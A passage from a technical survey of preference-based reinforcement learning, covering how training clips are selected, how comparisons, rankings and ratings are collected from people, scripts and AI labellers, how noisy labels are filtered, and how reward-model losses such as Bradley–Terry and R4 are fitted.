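Uniform sampling from recent trajectories is a sensible starting point. It needs no ensemble, and in B-Pref's code it only requires a smaller buffer for candidate clips. On a hard task, disagreement sampling from the same recent trajectories is worth testing against it. With either method, it helps to watch some of the selected clips. If most of them show movements the agent no longer makes, the buffer is too large. If the same odd movement keeps appearing, the ensemble is probably reacting to outliers.

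Selecting only recent clips increases the risk that the finished reward model will guide a newly initialised agent poorly. In Hu's navigation task, the learned reward could differ from the true reward and still guide the agent better, because it penalised detours more strictly. This helps the agent in training, but it adds to the risk of reusing the model.

Another problem is that if the program simply takes the highest-scoring pairs, several may show the same event, and after the first label the others add little. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose batches of comparisons with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for finding the most informative measurements. They prove limits on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, under assumptions about its learning algorithm. Using batches also lets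 several people label at the same time.

### Steering the agent towards informative behaviour

A selection rule can only choose from what the agent has done. UBP2 therefore also changes how the agent acts while labels are still available. It trains ensembles to predict three things: the reward, the next state, and the value, meaning the return expected after the end of a plan. Before each action, the program simulates several hundred action sequences, each 7 or 11 steps long, and looks for the one with the highest score:

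Σ γᵗ (r + λᵣσᵣ + λ_dσ_d) + γᴴ (q + λ_qσ_q).

The sum runs over the H steps of the plan. Here r is the predicted reward and q the predicted value at the end, while σᵣ, σ_d and σ_q measure the uncertainty about the reward, the next state and the value. The program adjusts the weights λ during training. The agent carries out only the first action, and then the program plans again. A plan can score well because it is expected to bring high reward or because its outcome is uncertain, so the agent tries promising behaviour whose results it cannot yet predict well. Once the label budget runs out, the planner stops and an ordinary policy takes over.

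Nabail and colleagues tested versions of UBP2 on ten robot-arm tasks, with a scripted teacher. The figures are success rates averaged over the whole of training, so they reflect speed as well as final performance:

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1 |
| No reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5 |
| No optimistic choice of pairs | 69.3 |
| Reward uncertainty and optimistic choice of pairs only | 67.7 |
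| No uncertainty in planning and no optimistic choice of pairs | 62.6 |

Choosing pairs optimistically added almost seven points, despite the odd formula. In a separate comparison, it also beat disagreement and entropy sampling on the harder tasks. Including uncertainty about the reward made hardly any difference to planning when the other two kinds of uncertainty were included. Small gaps in the table mean little, because most versions had only five runs per task and results on single tasks often varied by ten points or more. The approach also depends on predicting what the robot's actions will do. When the agent worked from camera images, methods without planning did better than UBP2 on Cheetah.

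Other methods widen the choice of clips without planning ahead. *SENIOR* gives the agent extra reward for states that it has seldom visited and people seem to prefer. *PB²* (2025) trains one main agent on the learned reward alongside several others that it pushes to behave differently, and draws clips from the recent trajectories of all of them. This gives the labeller clips that differ more, but the extra agents need computing power and practice time.

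### How long a segment should be

The program also has to select how much of a trajectory to show. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. A longer clip covers more behaviour, but its label applies only to the clip as a whole. If a walker takes four good steps and then stumbles, a label that ranks the clip as worse doesn't identify the stumble as the reason. The reward model has to learn that from comparisons of many clips.

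Single frames did much worse. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from them. Lee and colleagues also found on Quadruped that longer segments worked better than single steps, and suggested that they give the reward model more context. Coverage may be part of the reason. With 1,400 comparisons, pairs of 50-step segments show the teacher up to

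1,400 × 2 × 50 = 140,000 steps,

while pairs of single steps show 2,800. Both groups used scripted teachers for these tests, which calculate the reward of a single step exactly, so the poor results do not come from people struggling to interpret a still image.

The time human labellers spend on each clip matters too. Christiano and colleagues noticed that people needed a while to understand what was happening in even a very short clip. Beyond a certain length, labelling time grew roughly in line with clip length. They tried to choose the shortest length at which this was the case, so that labellers spent little of their time working out the situation, and settled on one to two seconds.

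The best clip length depends on the task. Lee and colleagues used 50 steps for walking and running robots and 10 for robot arms. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Q\*bert were confusing, which may be why their agent never learned to pass the first level from human labels. For a study in which people rated a hopping robot, Kharyal and colleagues found 50 steps too short to judge the behaviour. They allowed up to 200 but no more, because much longer clips tend to make the reward harder to learn. Before training starts, a few people can label the same trial clips at two or three lengths. If they often skip pairs or contradict one another at the shortest length, the clips are too short.

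## Collecting the labels: comparisons, rankings, ratings and their errors

Once the program has picked some clips, the labeller can say which of two is better, rank several or rate each one alone. These labels differ in how much information they give the reward model, how many clips the labeller has to watch and how much harm a wrong answer does.

### How much a label can convey

In information theory, an answer that picks one of n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits. A comparison without ties has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. Four clips have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so a ranking of four carries up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and it implies an answer for all six pairs. A rating requires the labeller to watch only one clip.

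| Label | Clips watched | Maximum bits | Bits per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Comparison with ties allowed | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Rating in 3 classes | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Rating in 10 classes | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Real labels carry less information than this. If a labeller puts 60 of 100 clips in the lowest of five classes and ten in each of the others, a rating carries 1.8 bits on average instead of 2.3. A finer scale adds no information if the labeller can't use it consistently.

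Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores, although scores should be the best labels by this measure. They also tried both forms with a scripted teacher. For scores, the teacher supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made the totals hard to predict, while a comparison depends only on their order. On the Atari games they had clipped the rewards, so the model in effect had to predict only their sign. Neither form was consistently better there, though the two often gave different results. The scripted scores contained no errors, so this test doesn't measure how well people would score clips.

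### Ratings

A rating applies to a single clip, as a score does, but doesn't require an exact number. Kharyal and colleagues compared rating methods with comparison methods using the same number of scripted labels for each, so the comparison methods used twice as many clips. These are some of the average final returns, from five runs each. White and colleagues published the earlier rating method in 2024.

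| Task | Comparisons (PEBBLE) | Ratings (earlier method) | Ratings (R4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 246 | 77 | 737 |
| Cheetah, running | 464 | 111 | 748 |
| Quadruped, walking | 107 | 438 | 501 |
| Quadruped, running | 215 | 467 | 451 |
| Humanoid, standing | 30 | 5 | 537 |

On Quadruped, both rating methods did far better than comparisons. But on the walker and Cheetah, the earlier rating method did much worse than PEBBLE, so ratings alone can't explain R4's success. R4 also fits its reward model to the ratings differently, and has its own labelling schedule and rule for picking clips.

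Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from eight people, seven of whom had a background in computing. Seven people rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged hopping robot. The clips came from the training history of an agent that had already trained on the true reward, so the labels were offline. Each person rated 159 clips of the arm or 115 of the hopper, or both, and the researchers used a random 100 of these ratings per task. The whole session took about an hour.

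Participants could choose their own scale, add a lower class if they saw a clip worse than any before, and skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. Despite this variety, R4's agents reached an average return of 1,410 on the hopper, against 724 for the earlier rating method, and −28 against −45 on the arm, where zero is best. On the arm, scripted ratings gave only slightly better results than human ones.

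The participants reported little effort, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is weak evidence that ratings are easier than comparisons, because nobody in the study made comparisons. The researchers also added the workload survey after the first three people had finished, so at most five answered it. In addition, the instructions described several hops as better than one hop, and one hop as better than falling over. Rating would probably take more thought on a task without such guidance.

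People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that human feedback captures preferences missing from the true reward, but inconsistent use of the rating scale would produce the same pattern.

### Building rankings out of comparisons

A ranking carries more information than a comparison, but people may struggle to keep several clips in mind at once. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2023) therefore proposed SeqRank, which collects only comparisons and infers further preferences from them. It assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers clip B to clip A and clip D to clip B also prefers D to A.

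SeqRank has two versions. In the sequential version, the labeller compares each new clip with the one just before it. In the root version, the labeller compares each new clip with the best one so far. Suppose there are five walker clips, A to E, and their true order from worst to best is C, A, E, B, D. In the root version, the labeller answers four questions:

1. A or B? B is better.
2. B or C? B is better.
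3. B or D? D is better, so D also beats A and C.
4. D or E? D is better.

These four answers determine the order of six of the ten pairs. In the sequential version, the third question compares C and D instead, and the four answers determine the order of only four pairs. The sequential version gives extra pairs only when several clips in a row get steadily better or worse.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiRE, which builds a complete ranking. It uses binary search to place each new clip in an ordered list. The labeller compares the new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. If the labeller calls a tie, the new clip joins the other clip's group and the search ends. Ranking five clips this way takes up to eight questions, and comparing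 every pair would take only ten, so short lists save little. Ranking 100 clips takes at most 573 questions and settles all 4,950 pairs.

The table shows what each method gets from about 100 questions. The SeqRank figures are averages over clips that arrive in random order, and the LiRE figures assume the longest searches and no ties.

| Method | Different clips shown | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|
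| Separate pairs | 200 | 100 |
| SeqRank, sequential | 101 | 139 |
| SeqRank, root | 101 | 192 |
| LiRE | 26 | 325 |

The root version settles as many pairs with 100 questions as separate pairwise comparisons would with 192. LiRE saves even more questions, but the labeller sees only 26 different clips, so the reward model learns a lot about a narrow sample of behaviour. Choi and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting the questions per list and building several shorter lists.

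Pairs from the same ranking also overlap, so 192 of them give the reward model less information than 192 separate comparisons would, but they still seem to help. Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank on simulated robots with scripted labels and ten runs per task. The root version raised the average return on five movement tasks by 29 per cent over separate pairs, and the average success rate on six robot-arm tasks by 25 per cent. The gain was only 5 per cent on the walker, where separate pairs already worked well, but on Quadruped the return rose from 354 to 729. The sequential version gained 10 per cent on the movement tasks and almost nothing on the arm tasks.

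Hwang and colleagues also tested the method with 35 people on Cheetah. Five trained agents from scratch with 200 labels, and agents trained with the root version earned 48 per cent more reward than those trained with separate pairs. The other 30 people gave 20 labels each to adjust agents that had already trained on scripted labels. On a satisfaction scale from one to five, participants gave separate pairs 2.20, the sequential version 3.00 and the root version 3.93. They found it convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite so far, presumably because they already knew one of the two clips.

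A wrong answer does more damage in a ranking than in a separate pair. If the labeller gets the first question wrong when placing a clip in a list of 25, the clip goes into the wrong half and may be out of order with a dozen others. In the root version, if the labeller wrongly prefers a poor clip to the favourite, that clip also counts as better than every clip the favourite has beaten. Choi and colleagues report that LiRE worked well with noisy labels and with human labellers, but they designed it for offline feedback. During online training, the clips in a long list go out of date as the agent improves. The root version suits online training better because it can start again in each round and shows the labeller a new clip with almost every question.

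### Ties and pairs that nobody can compare

A tie trains the reward model to give the two clips the same total reward, while a skipped pair has no effect on the model.

Ties can be more useful than forced choices. In *B-Pref*, one scripted teacher always picked the clip with the higher true reward, however small the difference, and another called a tie if the difference was below a threshold. On Quadruped, agents did better with the second teacher, and also with one that skipped pairs in which both clips were poor. Even a correct choice between two nearly equal clips pushes the reward model to separate them.

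The program can be choosing pairs well even if many of them are labelled as ties. *B-Pref* found that the uncertainty rules for picking pairs led to high returns, even though they produced more ties than the other rules. A high share of ties is more worrying if the agent isn't improving or if labellers are using "equal" when they mean "don't know". The labelling page should therefore have a separate button for each answer, and the instructions should explain the difference.

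### People, scripts and AI models as labellers

Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or roughly 700 to 1,200 labels an hour. Scripted teachers are faster but need the true reward, so several groups have tried using language models to label comparisons, or vision-language models, which also accept images.

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model from OpenAI, rank still images of a robot arm by how far it had got with its task. Single images were enough because a picture can show how far a drawer is open. After a warm-up phase, the program queried GPT-5.6 Luna four times in each of 182 rounds, 728 times in total. For the results in the table, the reward model learned from the pairs implied by each ranking. The last three columns give the average final success rate over five runs, in per cent.

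| Images per question | Pairs implied in a full run | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 728 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| 3 | 2,184 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| 4 | 4,368 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| 5 | 7,280 | 89 | 47 | 7 |

For the same number of questions, rankings of four gave six times as many pairs as comparisons did, but they didn't clearly improve the results. The door and button averages have standard errors of 4 to 22 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The button task result for five images may be low because the model had trouble ranking so many similar pictures. Fitting each ranking as a whole, instead of splitting it into pairs, made no significant difference once Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

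Asking fewer questions reduced performance more. With one three-image ranking per round instead of four, average success on the drawer fell from 83 to 55 per cent, and two of the five runs failed completely. The labels also depended on a favourable setup. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several camera positions, and they made the robot transparent so that it didn't block the view. The models they tried struggled with grasping tasks. In a preliminary test on a simple reaching task, a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, never produced a successful policy.

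AI models have particular trouble judging the poor behaviour agents show early in training. Tu, Sun and colleagues, in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2025), converted clips of a robot arm into lists of coordinates and had GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, compare them. On a button-pressing task, it agreed with a scripted teacher only 58.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, and the agent never learned the task. In one example, the arm drifted upwards in the first clip and backwards to the left in the second. Neither movement reached the button, and people would also have found it hard to say which was better.

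Information theory shows how little such labels are worth. If a comparison is right with probability p, and the errors are random, it carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. At 58.2 per cent this comes to 0.02 bits, so it takes about 50 such labels to convey as much as one reliable comparison.

Tu and colleagues improved the labels in two ways:

- **Asking twice.** The program asked about each pair again with the clips in the opposite order and dropped the pair if the answers conflicted. Accuracy rose to 64.8 per cent, or 0.06 bits per label. In the finished method, this check discarded 34 to 38 per cent of the pairs.
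- **Inventing better clips.** The language model also wrote an imaginary trajectory that did the task better than the preferred clip, and the program labelled the imaginary one as the winner. These trajectories didn't have to be physically possible. As the agent improved, its clips became easier to judge, and accuracy rose to 72.3 per cent, or 0.15 bits.

With both changes, agents performed about as well as with scripted labels on several of the eight tasks, though they learned more slowly on some. Using only imaginary clips often made training unstable later. Tu and colleagues also tried recording conflicting answers as ties, which made the reward model worse. This is consistent with the difference between a tie and a skipped pair, because an answer that changes when the clips swap places is not a judgment that they are equally good.

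A larger model, GPT-4o, labelled more accurately and called more ties, but cost about 20 times as much. Newer models may be more accurate still. Before relying on any model, it is worth checking how often its labels match people's on a sample of early clips.

### Imperfect teachers

*B-Pref* uses scripted teachers to imitate some of the mistakes people make when labelling. In the table, R₁ and R₂ are the total true rewards of the two clips, and H is the number of steps in a clip.

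| Teacher | Rule |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stochastic | Picks clip 1 with probability exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)), with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Answers like the oracle, but reverses the answer with probability ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Drops the pair if both totals are below a threshold |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Picks the clip with the higher weighted total Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ, with γ = 0.9 |

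The stochastic teacher mostly errs on close pairs. It picks the better clip 52 per cent of the time when the totals differ by 0.1, 73 per cent when they differ by 1 and 99 per cent when they differ by 5. The mistake teacher is as likely to misjudge a fall as a slightly shorter stride. The myopic teacher imitates a person who remembers the end of a clip best, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two-thirds of the weight.

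*B-Pref* tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO with each teacher on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. By the formula above, reversing 10 per cent of the answers at random lowers the information in a comparison from 1 bit to 0.53. Fitting the reward model to the wrong labels can also distort its rewards, which adds to the damage.

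Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming in their loss function that 10 per cent of answers are random. Label smoothing, a standard technique that trains the model to be slightly less certain, did not help with wrong labels in *B-Pref*.

### Filtering out wrong labels

Another remedy is to look for labels that the reward model finds implausible. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, rely on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. While the model is still learning, a label that strongly contradicts its prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong. Each time the reward model trains, RIME calculates

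D = −ln P(labelled winner)

for every label, where P is the probability that the model gives to the clip the labeller preferred. It then compares D with two limits:

1. If D is below the lower limit, RIME keeps the label.
2. If D is between the limits, RIME leaves the label out of this update.
3. If D is above the upper limit, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.

The upper limit is fixed in advance, while the lower one changes during training:

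lower limit = −ln ρ + αρ + βₜs.

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels that RIME trusted in the previous update, and α is a constant of at most 0.5. If ρ = 0.2, the model gave the labelled winner at least an 82 per cent chance for every trusted label. If the labeller had reversed one of those answers by mistake, the labelled winner would have had at most an 18 per cent chance, and D would have been at least 1.71. The first two terms of the limit also add up to 1.71 when α = 0.5. The last term is s, the standard deviation of D, multiplied by a weight βₜ that shrinks during training. It makes the filter more lenient, so that RIME doesn't throw out good labels just because they describe unfamiliar behaviour.

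The filter relies on the reward model's predictions, so a poor model may reject correct labels and then be trained on its own errors. To give it a better start, Cheng and colleagues first train the reward model to predict the exploration reward that the agent receives before labelling begins. This also reduces a drop in performance that they saw when agents switched from exploring to learning the task. However, the pretrained model favours unfamiliar states, and its predictions don't yet reflect the task.

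On six simulated robot tasks with randomly reversed labels, Cheng and colleagues report that RIME significantly outperformed existing methods. However, in later runs reported in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, RIME's average return on the walker fell from 848 out of a maximum of 1,000 with 10 per cent of the labels reversed at random to 633 with 20 per cent, 363 with 30 per cent and 120 with 40 per cent.

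### Errors that depend on the clips

People are more likely to make mistakes when two clips are similar or when they have to notice a small detail, such as a ball partly hidden behind a goal. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise* imitates this pattern by reversing labels on particular kinds of pairs. The table shows RIME's average final returns over five runs for three robots, with 10 and 40 per cent of the labels wrong.

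| Which labels are wrong | Walker 10% | Walker 40% | Cheetah 10% | Cheetah 40% | Quadruped 10% | Quadruped 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 575 | 102 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 443 | 89 |
| Pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 460 | 120 |
| Pairs chosen by both measures | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 | 326 | 91 |

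On Cheetah, errors on pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards did severe harm at an error rate of 40 per cent. RIME can't easily detect these errors, because the reward model's predictions for such pairs don't strongly favour either answer. On the walker, errors on clips with similar movements did less harm than random errors, and the return at 40 per cent was three times as high. Similar clips tend to have similar true rewards, so confusing them distorts the reward model less. Individual runs often differed by 100 points or more, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

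Vision-language models make errors of this kind too. In the same study, the smallest of three Qwen2.5-VL models got 46 per cent of its comparisons wrong on a task of balancing a pole on a cart, mostly when the images were nearly identical. The agent still learned the task, with a return of −201, against −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. The largest model got fewer than 1 per cent wrong. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, even the largest model got 30 per cent wrong, and no agent learned the task. The larger models had only one run each.

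A filter built for random errors may not help with these. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, three methods without a filter, across types and amounts of error. RIME was not the best method in 94 per cent of cases on Cheetah, 63 per cent on the walker and 56 per cent on Quadruped. SURF, which uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, often did worst on Cheetah, possibly because it multiplied the teacher's errors. RUNE tended to be the most stable.

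It therefore makes sense to measure the errors before choosing a remedy. One way is to show labellers some pairs a second time, with the clips in the opposite order. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the two will conflict about 18 per cent of the time. If most conflicts involve nearly identical clips, they probably do little harm, and a tie button may be enough. If people also contradict themselves about clear differences, such as a fall, asking three people and taking the majority answer would cut a 10 per cent error rate to about 3 per cent, but would require three times as many labels. If everyone overlooks the same detail, a majority vote doesn't help, and the labellers need a longer clip or a better camera angle.

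## Fitting the reward model to the labels

Labels record which clips are better, but training the agent requires a numerical reward at every step. To learn this reward from the labels, researchers choose a formula that converts the reward model's outputs into the probability of each possible label. They then adjust the model to make the collected labels as probable as possible.

### The Bradley–Terry model

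Most methods that learn from comparisons use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for two segments, and let p be the probability that the labeller prefers segment 1. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the totals:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = R₁ − R₂.

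Solving for p gives

p = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

which is also the formula behind the disagreement and entropy rules for picking segments. If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, p is 0.73.

If the answers are independent of one another, the probability of the whole set of labels is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, the cross-entropy loss, which the program minimises:

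loss = −Σ [μ ln p + (1 − μ) ln(1 − p)].

Here μ is 1 if the labeller preferred segment 1, 0 if the labeller preferred segment 2, and 0.5 for a tie. For the pair with totals of 2 and 1, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeller preferred segment 1 and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the labeller preferred segment 2. For a tie, the loss is 0.81; it is lowest, at 0.69, when the two totals are equal.

The correction is larger when the model gave the label a lower probability. If segment 1 wins, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p = 0.27 as the gap between the totals widens. If segment 2 wins, it falls at a rate of p = 0.73 as the gap narrows. Because each total is a sum, the loss has the same gradient with respect to the predicted reward of every step in a segment, whether or not that step affected the label.

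The formula implies that people almost never misjudge an obvious pair, since p approaches 1 as the gap grows. The allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for 10 per cent random answers corrects this. With half of the random answers going to each segment, the probability becomes

p′ = 0.9p + 0.05.

For totals of 2 and 1, the allowance lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71. It matters more when the model strongly favours the labelled loser. If the loser's total is higher by 10, the loss without the allowance is 10, as much as the combined loss from 32 correct labels on the first pair. With the allowance, the loss on any one label is at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.

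### Rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best segment, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If R₁ to R_K are the predicted totals in the labelled order, the probability of the ranking is

P = Π exp(Rₖ) / (exp(Rₖ) + exp(Rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(R_K)),

where the product runs over the places in the ranking. Suppose the totals are 2, 1 and 0 in the labelled order:

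1. The first segment wins against all three with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67.
2. The second wins against the one that remains with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73.
3. The last segment has no rival left, so its probability is 1.

The product is 0.49, which gives a loss of 0.72. The reverse order has a probability of 0.02. With two segments, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

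The program can also split the ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each. In this example the losses for the three pairs add up to 0.31 + 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.75. Splitting treats the three comparisons as independent, although they came from one ranking. The comparisons can turn out in eight ways, two of which are circular, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The split model assigns some probability to these circular outcomes, which no ranking can produce.

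In theory, keeping the ranking whole should use the labels more efficiently than splitting it. Katkuri and colleagues cite proofs of this for large amounts of data, but also work in which splitting did better in practice. In their own robot-arm tests, the two losses did not differ significantly, and Plackett–Luce, which keeps the ranking whole, had the higher average success rate in only three of nine comparisons.

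The choice between the Plackett–Luce loss and the pairwise loss can depend on convenience. Plackett–Luce in this form needs a complete order, while SeqRank leaves the order of some pairs undetermined, so its labels suit the pairwise loss. Splitting a ranking into pairs also changes its weight in the loss. A ranking of five contributes ten terms, so when a dataset mixes rankings with single comparisons, it is sensible to divide each ranking's terms by the number of terms.

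### Two losses for ratings

With ratings, the formula has to connect the predicted return of a single clip with a class. White and colleagues' method from 2024 divides the scale of returns into bands. It rescales the predicted returns to lie between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the boundaries B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ of the n classes. For a predicted return G, the probability of class i is

Q(i) = exp(−k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(G − Bⱼ)(G − Bⱼ₊₁)),

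where k controls how sharply the classes are separated. The product (G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when G lies inside the band, so that class gets the highest probability. The loss is −ln Q(i) for the class the labeller chose.

Suppose there are three equally wide bands, for bad, neutral and good, and k is 10. A clip that the labeller rated neutral has a predicted return of 0.65, which is correctly inside the neutral band but close to its upper end at 0.67. The loss is 0.70, and it would fall to 0.51 if the predicted return moved to 0.5, the middle of the band. Training therefore pulls the predicted returns of all neutral clips towards the middle, even for clips that are nearly good. Kharyal and colleagues object that this ignores differences between clips in the same class. They prove that the labeller's true reward function may not minimise this loss, even when every rating is correct.

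Their own loss, which they call ranking mean squared error, uses only the order of the classes. The program repeats four steps:

1. It draws one rated clip from each class.
2. It predicts the discounted return of each clip.
3. It converts the returns into ranks, starting from 0 for the lowest.
4. It averages the squared differences between the ranks and the labelled classes.

In their example, the labeller put three trajectories in classes 1, 2 and 0, while the reward model's ranks for them are 0, 2 and 1. The model has the best trajectory right but has swapped the other two, so the loss is

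[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67.

If the model corrects the swap, the loss is zero, however far apart the three returns are.

Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so a small change in a predicted return usually leaves its rank the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the network. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which approximate the true ranks but change smoothly as returns get close to one another. The user sets how smooth they are. On a task of balancing two linked poles, 83 per cent of runs learned a successful policy when this setting was between 0.065 and 1.

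R4's online results also depend on its labelling schedule and its rule for picking clips, so Kharyal and colleagues used offline feedback to test the loss separately. They trained both rating methods on the same scripted ratings for three simulated tasks: Reacher, the two linked poles and a running robot. On every task, agents trained with R4's reward model either learned significantly faster or reached significantly higher final returns. R4 also remained stable when the number of classes changed, while the older method got worse.

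R4's loss has the disadvantage of giving rare classes a lot of weight. Each draw includes a clip from every class, so a clip that is alone in its class appears in every draw, and a mistake in its rating affects all of them. Merging very small classes with their neighbours before training would reduce this risk.

### What R4's theorems guarantee

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss is *complete* and *minimal*. A reward function fits the ratings if it gives every clip in a higher class a larger return than every clip in a lower class. Completeness means that every reward function that fits the ratings minimises the loss, and minimality means that no other function does. Narrowing this set further would require extra assumptions about what the labeller wants.

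The first theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The ratings contain no errors and come from a fixed reward function, with each class covering its own range of returns.
- The reward model is flexible enough to represent that function.
- The ranking step produces exact ranks.

A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by allowing each soft rank to be off by up to ε, as long as ε is below (√(2n) − 2) / (n − 2) for n classes. This limit is 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. The guarantee then covers every reward function whose loss is at most ε².

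These results describe which functions have the lowest loss, but they don't guarantee that training will find one. Exact ranks even make training harder, because they simplify the proof but give the program no direction in which to improve. The theorems also don't determine which of the functions that fit the ratings the program will find. Suppose that in all the rated walker clips, the faster walkers also lift their knees higher. A reward for knee height then fits the ratings as well as a reward for speed, and an agent trained on it may stand still and lift its knees. Only clips in which a faster walker doesn't lift its knees higher can rule this out.

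Ratings from people contain errors. In a separate analysis, Kharyal and colleagues show that when these errors are random, the loss leads the model to fit a clip's average rating. If people rate a clip neutral (1) 70 per cent of the time and good (2) 30 per cent, the best rank for it is 1.3. The model can still learn the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average. The analysis does not account for the fact that an error also changes the class from which R4 draws the clip.

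### What the labels leave undetermined

Many reward functions can explain the same set of comparisons equally well. They can differ in offset, scale and how they spread reward over a segment.

The simplest case is a constant offset, since adding the same number to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged. If all runs have the same length, the offset doesn't change which policy is best either, but it can if the agent is able to end a run early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the agent does best by never reaching the goal, although both functions fit the comparisons equally well. In the paper's grid-world experiments, the usual method did very badly on such tasks unless the offset was corrected.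 Making all runs equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

The scale of the learned rewards depends on how often the labeller makes mistakes. If people choose the better of two clips 73 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model sets the difference between the clips' total rewards to 1. Labels from a scripted teacher that never errs don't limit the scale. Multiplying total rewards of 2 and 1 by ten lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.00005, so training tends to keep increasing the rewards. Researchers usually rescale the rewards before the agent trains on them, which adjusts their scale and offset but doesn't correct the relative size of different rewards.

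The relative sizes of rewards matter when outcomes depend on chance. In another example from Knox and colleagues, the agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing is worth -10. On average, the gamble gains 0.5 if winning is worth 11 and loses 0.5 if winning is worth 9. But in both cases, a teacher who judges single outcomes without error prefers winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing, so no number of these labels can show whether the agent should gamble. Labels with random errors contain more information here, because people would make fewer mistakes on pairs with a larger difference in reward.

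The labels also leave uncertain how reward is spread over time. A three-step segment with rewards of 0, 0 and 3 has the same total as one with 1, 1 and 1. Segments that contain only some of these steps can distinguish the two, but only if the steps sometimes occur separately. If a walker always bends its knee just before a good stride, the reward model may give part of the reward to the bend. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their reward models gave positive rewards to behaviour that typically precedes high reward. This can help the agent by rewarding it sooner, but a newly initialised agent trained on such a reward model could learn to bend its knee without taking the stride.

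The usual formula also gives every moment in a clip equal weight. Christiano and colleagues note that this assumes people don't care when something happens in the clip, and that discounting within the clip would be a reasonable alternative. If labellers remember the end of a clip best and give it more weight, as B-Pref's myopic teacher does, the formula fits the reward model to their answers using the wrong weights.

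### Do people judge clips by summed reward?

A more basic assumption is that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. In one clip, a walking robot might run fast but start to tip over just as the clip ends. In another, the robot might stumble and regain its balance but barely move forward. The first clip may have the higher total reward because it ends before the fall, but many people would prefer the second.

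Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If the outcome of each action is certain, the regret of a segment is

V(start) − (total reward in the segment + V(end)),

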